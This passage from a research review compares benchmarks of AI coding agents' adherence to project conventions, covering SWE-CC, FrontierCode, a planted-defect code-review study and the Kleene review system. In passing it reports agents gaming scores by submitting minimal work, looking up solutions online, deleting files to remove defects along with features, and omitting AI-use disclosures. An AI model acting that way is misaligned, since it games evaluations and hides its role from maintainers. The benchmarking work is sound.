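That 43.1% covers all runs, whether or not the fix worked. For working fixes, Truong and colleagues report an average of 7.7 violations out of 22.6 applicable policies, or 34.1%. This understates the violation rate because the 22.6 includes policies for which the checker gave no verdict. Only about 18 policies per run got one, so working fixes also violated roughly 43% of the policies with a verdict.

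Much of the problem comes from policies on AI assistance. They make up 4% of the list but apply to nearly every change. Judging by the category figures, they account for about 39% of all violations, and without them the violation rate would be around 33%. An agent cannot honestly satisfy some of these policies. Eighteen checks, most of them in this category, involve something only a person can do, such as certifying that a human has read and understood the change.

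The same policies complicate another of the benchmark's findings, that half of the violations happen while the agent is working and don't show up in the final code. These include skipping a test run, but Truong and colleagues' definitions also count breaking rules about disclosing AI use, so missing disclosures may account for many of them.

Agents rarely read the guides on their own. Even when given a link and told to look, they tried to open a policy document in only 29% of runs and retrieved any policy text in 13%. When the guides were in a local file, agents opened it in 92% of runs, but average compliance rose only from 57% to 66%, so some of the remaining failures must have causes other than not finding the rules. The file helped a lot with commit messages, where the rules are short and specific, but hardly at all with language style, where the models already did well.

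An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. Truong and colleagues describe a one-line commit with no pull request text that triggers six policies and follows all of them, scoring 100%. A fuller submission follows 23 of 24 and scores 96%. Because every task is a bug fix, 304 of the 823 policies did not apply in any run.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

SWE-CC gives a missing full stop the same weight as a missing test, although maintainers would not. For FrontierCode, maintainers decided how much each fault matters. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Their company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

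A criterion is blocking if a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Some criteria use ordinary tests. Others run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Others limit which files and how many lines the agent may change. A language model judges style and design.

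In one task, the agent had to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ project and use it for every warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The first line of the warning goes through the new helper, while the second goes straight to the error output. Both currently end up in the same place, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the two lines will be separated. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so Opus 4.8's change scored zero even though it printed the right text.

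Such strictness would be unfair if a criterion accepted only the maintainer's preferred solution, so each task's author had to write a valid alternative and check that it passed. The author also had to try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution.

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The next version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from 27 October, introduces a harder set with 55% more repositories and 43% more blocking criteria. The table gives five models' percentage scores on it, and how many points lower these are than on version 1.1:

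| Model | Version 2.0 | Drop in points | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 10.5 | 53.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 44.2 |

Version 2.0 puts more weight on unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, the agent should also find and fix the same bug in a similar part. These requirements may not explain the lower scores, because the reference solutions also change 89% more lines than before, and larger changes are harder to get right.

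FrontierCode is the most realistic test here of whether a change is acceptable, but it doesn't isolate how well a model follows conventions. A change may score zero because of a bug, a missing test or a breach of style. Cognition reports the score and the share of changes that pass every blocking criterion, but neither figure separates these causes. A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes, because a mergeable change can score well below 100%.

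### Spotting a breach in someone else's change

There is much less evidence on how well models enforce conventions. Benchmarks of AI code review, such as *SWE-PRBench*, usually compare a model's comments with human reviewers' comments, which cover ordinary bugs as well as project rules. Truong and colleagues list two benchmarks, SWE-Gate and SWE-SHIELD, whose rules come from past reviews, but both use the rules to grade agent-written patches. No public benchmark seems to report both detection rates and false-alarm rates for project-specific rules.

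The closest test is a small experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), which planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as one against starting raw threads in the storage code. Five more pull requests had no defects. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times and fixed anything they flagged as wrong. In other runs, the models first received output from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, showing where the defects were and what a repair should achieve.

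The table gives percentages of the 125 runs on faulty pull requests. A repair counts only if the code compiles and keeps the new feature.

| Model | Alone, repaired | Alone, defect gone | With the checker, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 38 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46 | 72 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 80 | 93 |

The first two columns differ mainly because agents often deleted a file that the pull request had added, which removed the defect along with the feature. Fable did this in 44 runs. Neither column measures how often agents detect breaches, because an agent may notice a breach and fail to repair it, or delete a file for another reason and remove the breach by accident.

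Repair rates depended heavily on the kind of rule. Working alone, the models repaired the defect in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when the code itself showed the problem, such as a renamed function whose old name was still in use elsewhere. They did so in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs when the defect was a broken architectural rule or a missing required test.

False alarms were common. When the models reviewed the five correct pull requests alone, they usually changed the code anyway. The instruction to fix any problems may have encouraged this, but a developer would probably give a similar one.

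CodeAssure found all 31 defects and flagged nothing in the five correct changes. That is encouraging, but the evidence is not independent because Wynter's company sells the checker. Five correct changes are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a checker that wrongly flagged 45% of correct changes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five. Nine free analysis tools together found only eight of the defects, but they ran without any setup for the projects' own rules.

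Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, studied Kleene, a review system at their company, GA technologies, that turns human reviewers' past comments into rules for a model to apply. Before keeping a comment, Kleene checks whether a model would have made the same point from the code alone. In 627 of 974 cases (64%), none of the model's attempts made the reviewer's point. Earlier filters had selected comments that seemed reusable, so the rate for all review comments may differ.

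Asada and colleagues wrote ten code changes that called for an objection. A model caught all ten when it had the relevant rule and eight when it had only the human reviewers' original discussion. Having the rule seems to help, but with ten cases the difference could be chance.

Results from everyday use are harder to interpret. Of the 464 rules the reviewer had a chance to apply, it cited 259 at least once, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. But a citation doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer detected a violation. In a sample of 79 comments that cited a rule, 45 didn't ask for any change.

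Asada and colleagues also checked 56 clauses in 12 rules against the reviewers' original discussions and found no source for 16 of the clauses. A system like this can therefore enforce a convention that came from a model rather than the reviewers.

Models do better when given the exact requirement. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judged whether submitted projects had broken explicit requirements, and 85% of its verdicts matched those of human reviewers.

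Even a fairly accurate reviewer can waste a lot of time if breaches are rare. If a share *p* of changes break a rule, the reviewer catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly objects to a share *f* of the others, then the share of its objections that are false is

(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*).

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. If one function in ten were faulty, 34.7% of the reviewers' objections would be to correct code under one set of correctness labels, and 59.2% under another. The lower figure implies that they objected to correct functions at about 6% of the rate at which they objected to faulty ones. If one change in 100 broke a project rule, a reviewer with the same ratio would be wrong in about 85% of its objections. Reviewing project rules may be easier or harder than reviewing short functions, but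 any reviewer that checks hundreds of rarely broken rules will face this problem of false objections.

### From explaining to complying

Someone choosing a model might hope that one which explains a codebase well will also follow its conventions. No study seems to have tested this directly by asking models to state a repository's conventions and then checking whether they follow them. SWE Atlas comes closest, because the same models answered questions and wrote tests in the same harness, and the two sets of tasks share some repositories. Combining its published results for seven models gives this comparison:

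| Model | Questions resolved | Project-wide conventions | Local conventions | Test placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 | 79 | 64 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36.0 | 82 | 69 | 56 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.0 | 81 | 66 | 49 |
| GLM 5 | 20.5 | 85 | 61 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5 | 82 | 58 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.1 | 79 | 60 | 72 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10.3 | 78 | 60 | 73 |

The three models that resolved the most questions also followed local conventions best, but they were the worst at putting tests in the right place and scored about the same as the other models on project-wide conventions. MiniMax M2.5 resolved less than a third as many questions as Opus 4.7 but scored only four points lower on project-wide conventions.

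Even the link with local conventions is weak evidence, because it rests on seven models and stronger models tend to do better at many things. SWE Atlas's questions also rarely concern conventions.

SWE-CC provides better evidence that knowing a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it. Its agents broke about a third of the policies that applied, even with a file of those policies available. An agent that had just opened the file could presumably repeat any of them if asked, so a correct answer about a convention is a poor guarantee that the model will follow it, especially for rules like AI disclosure.

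SWE-CC already contains most of the material needed for a direct test. Each policy comes with the sentence it was based on, which could serve as a reference answer, and a program that checks compliance. Most also have small examples of work that follows the policy and work that breaks it. Researchers could ask a model to state a policy, give it a task where the policy applies, and have it review one example of each kind. They should use a fresh session for each step because earlier questions could affect later behavior. For example, asking about the changelog policy would remind the model to write a changelog entry during the task.
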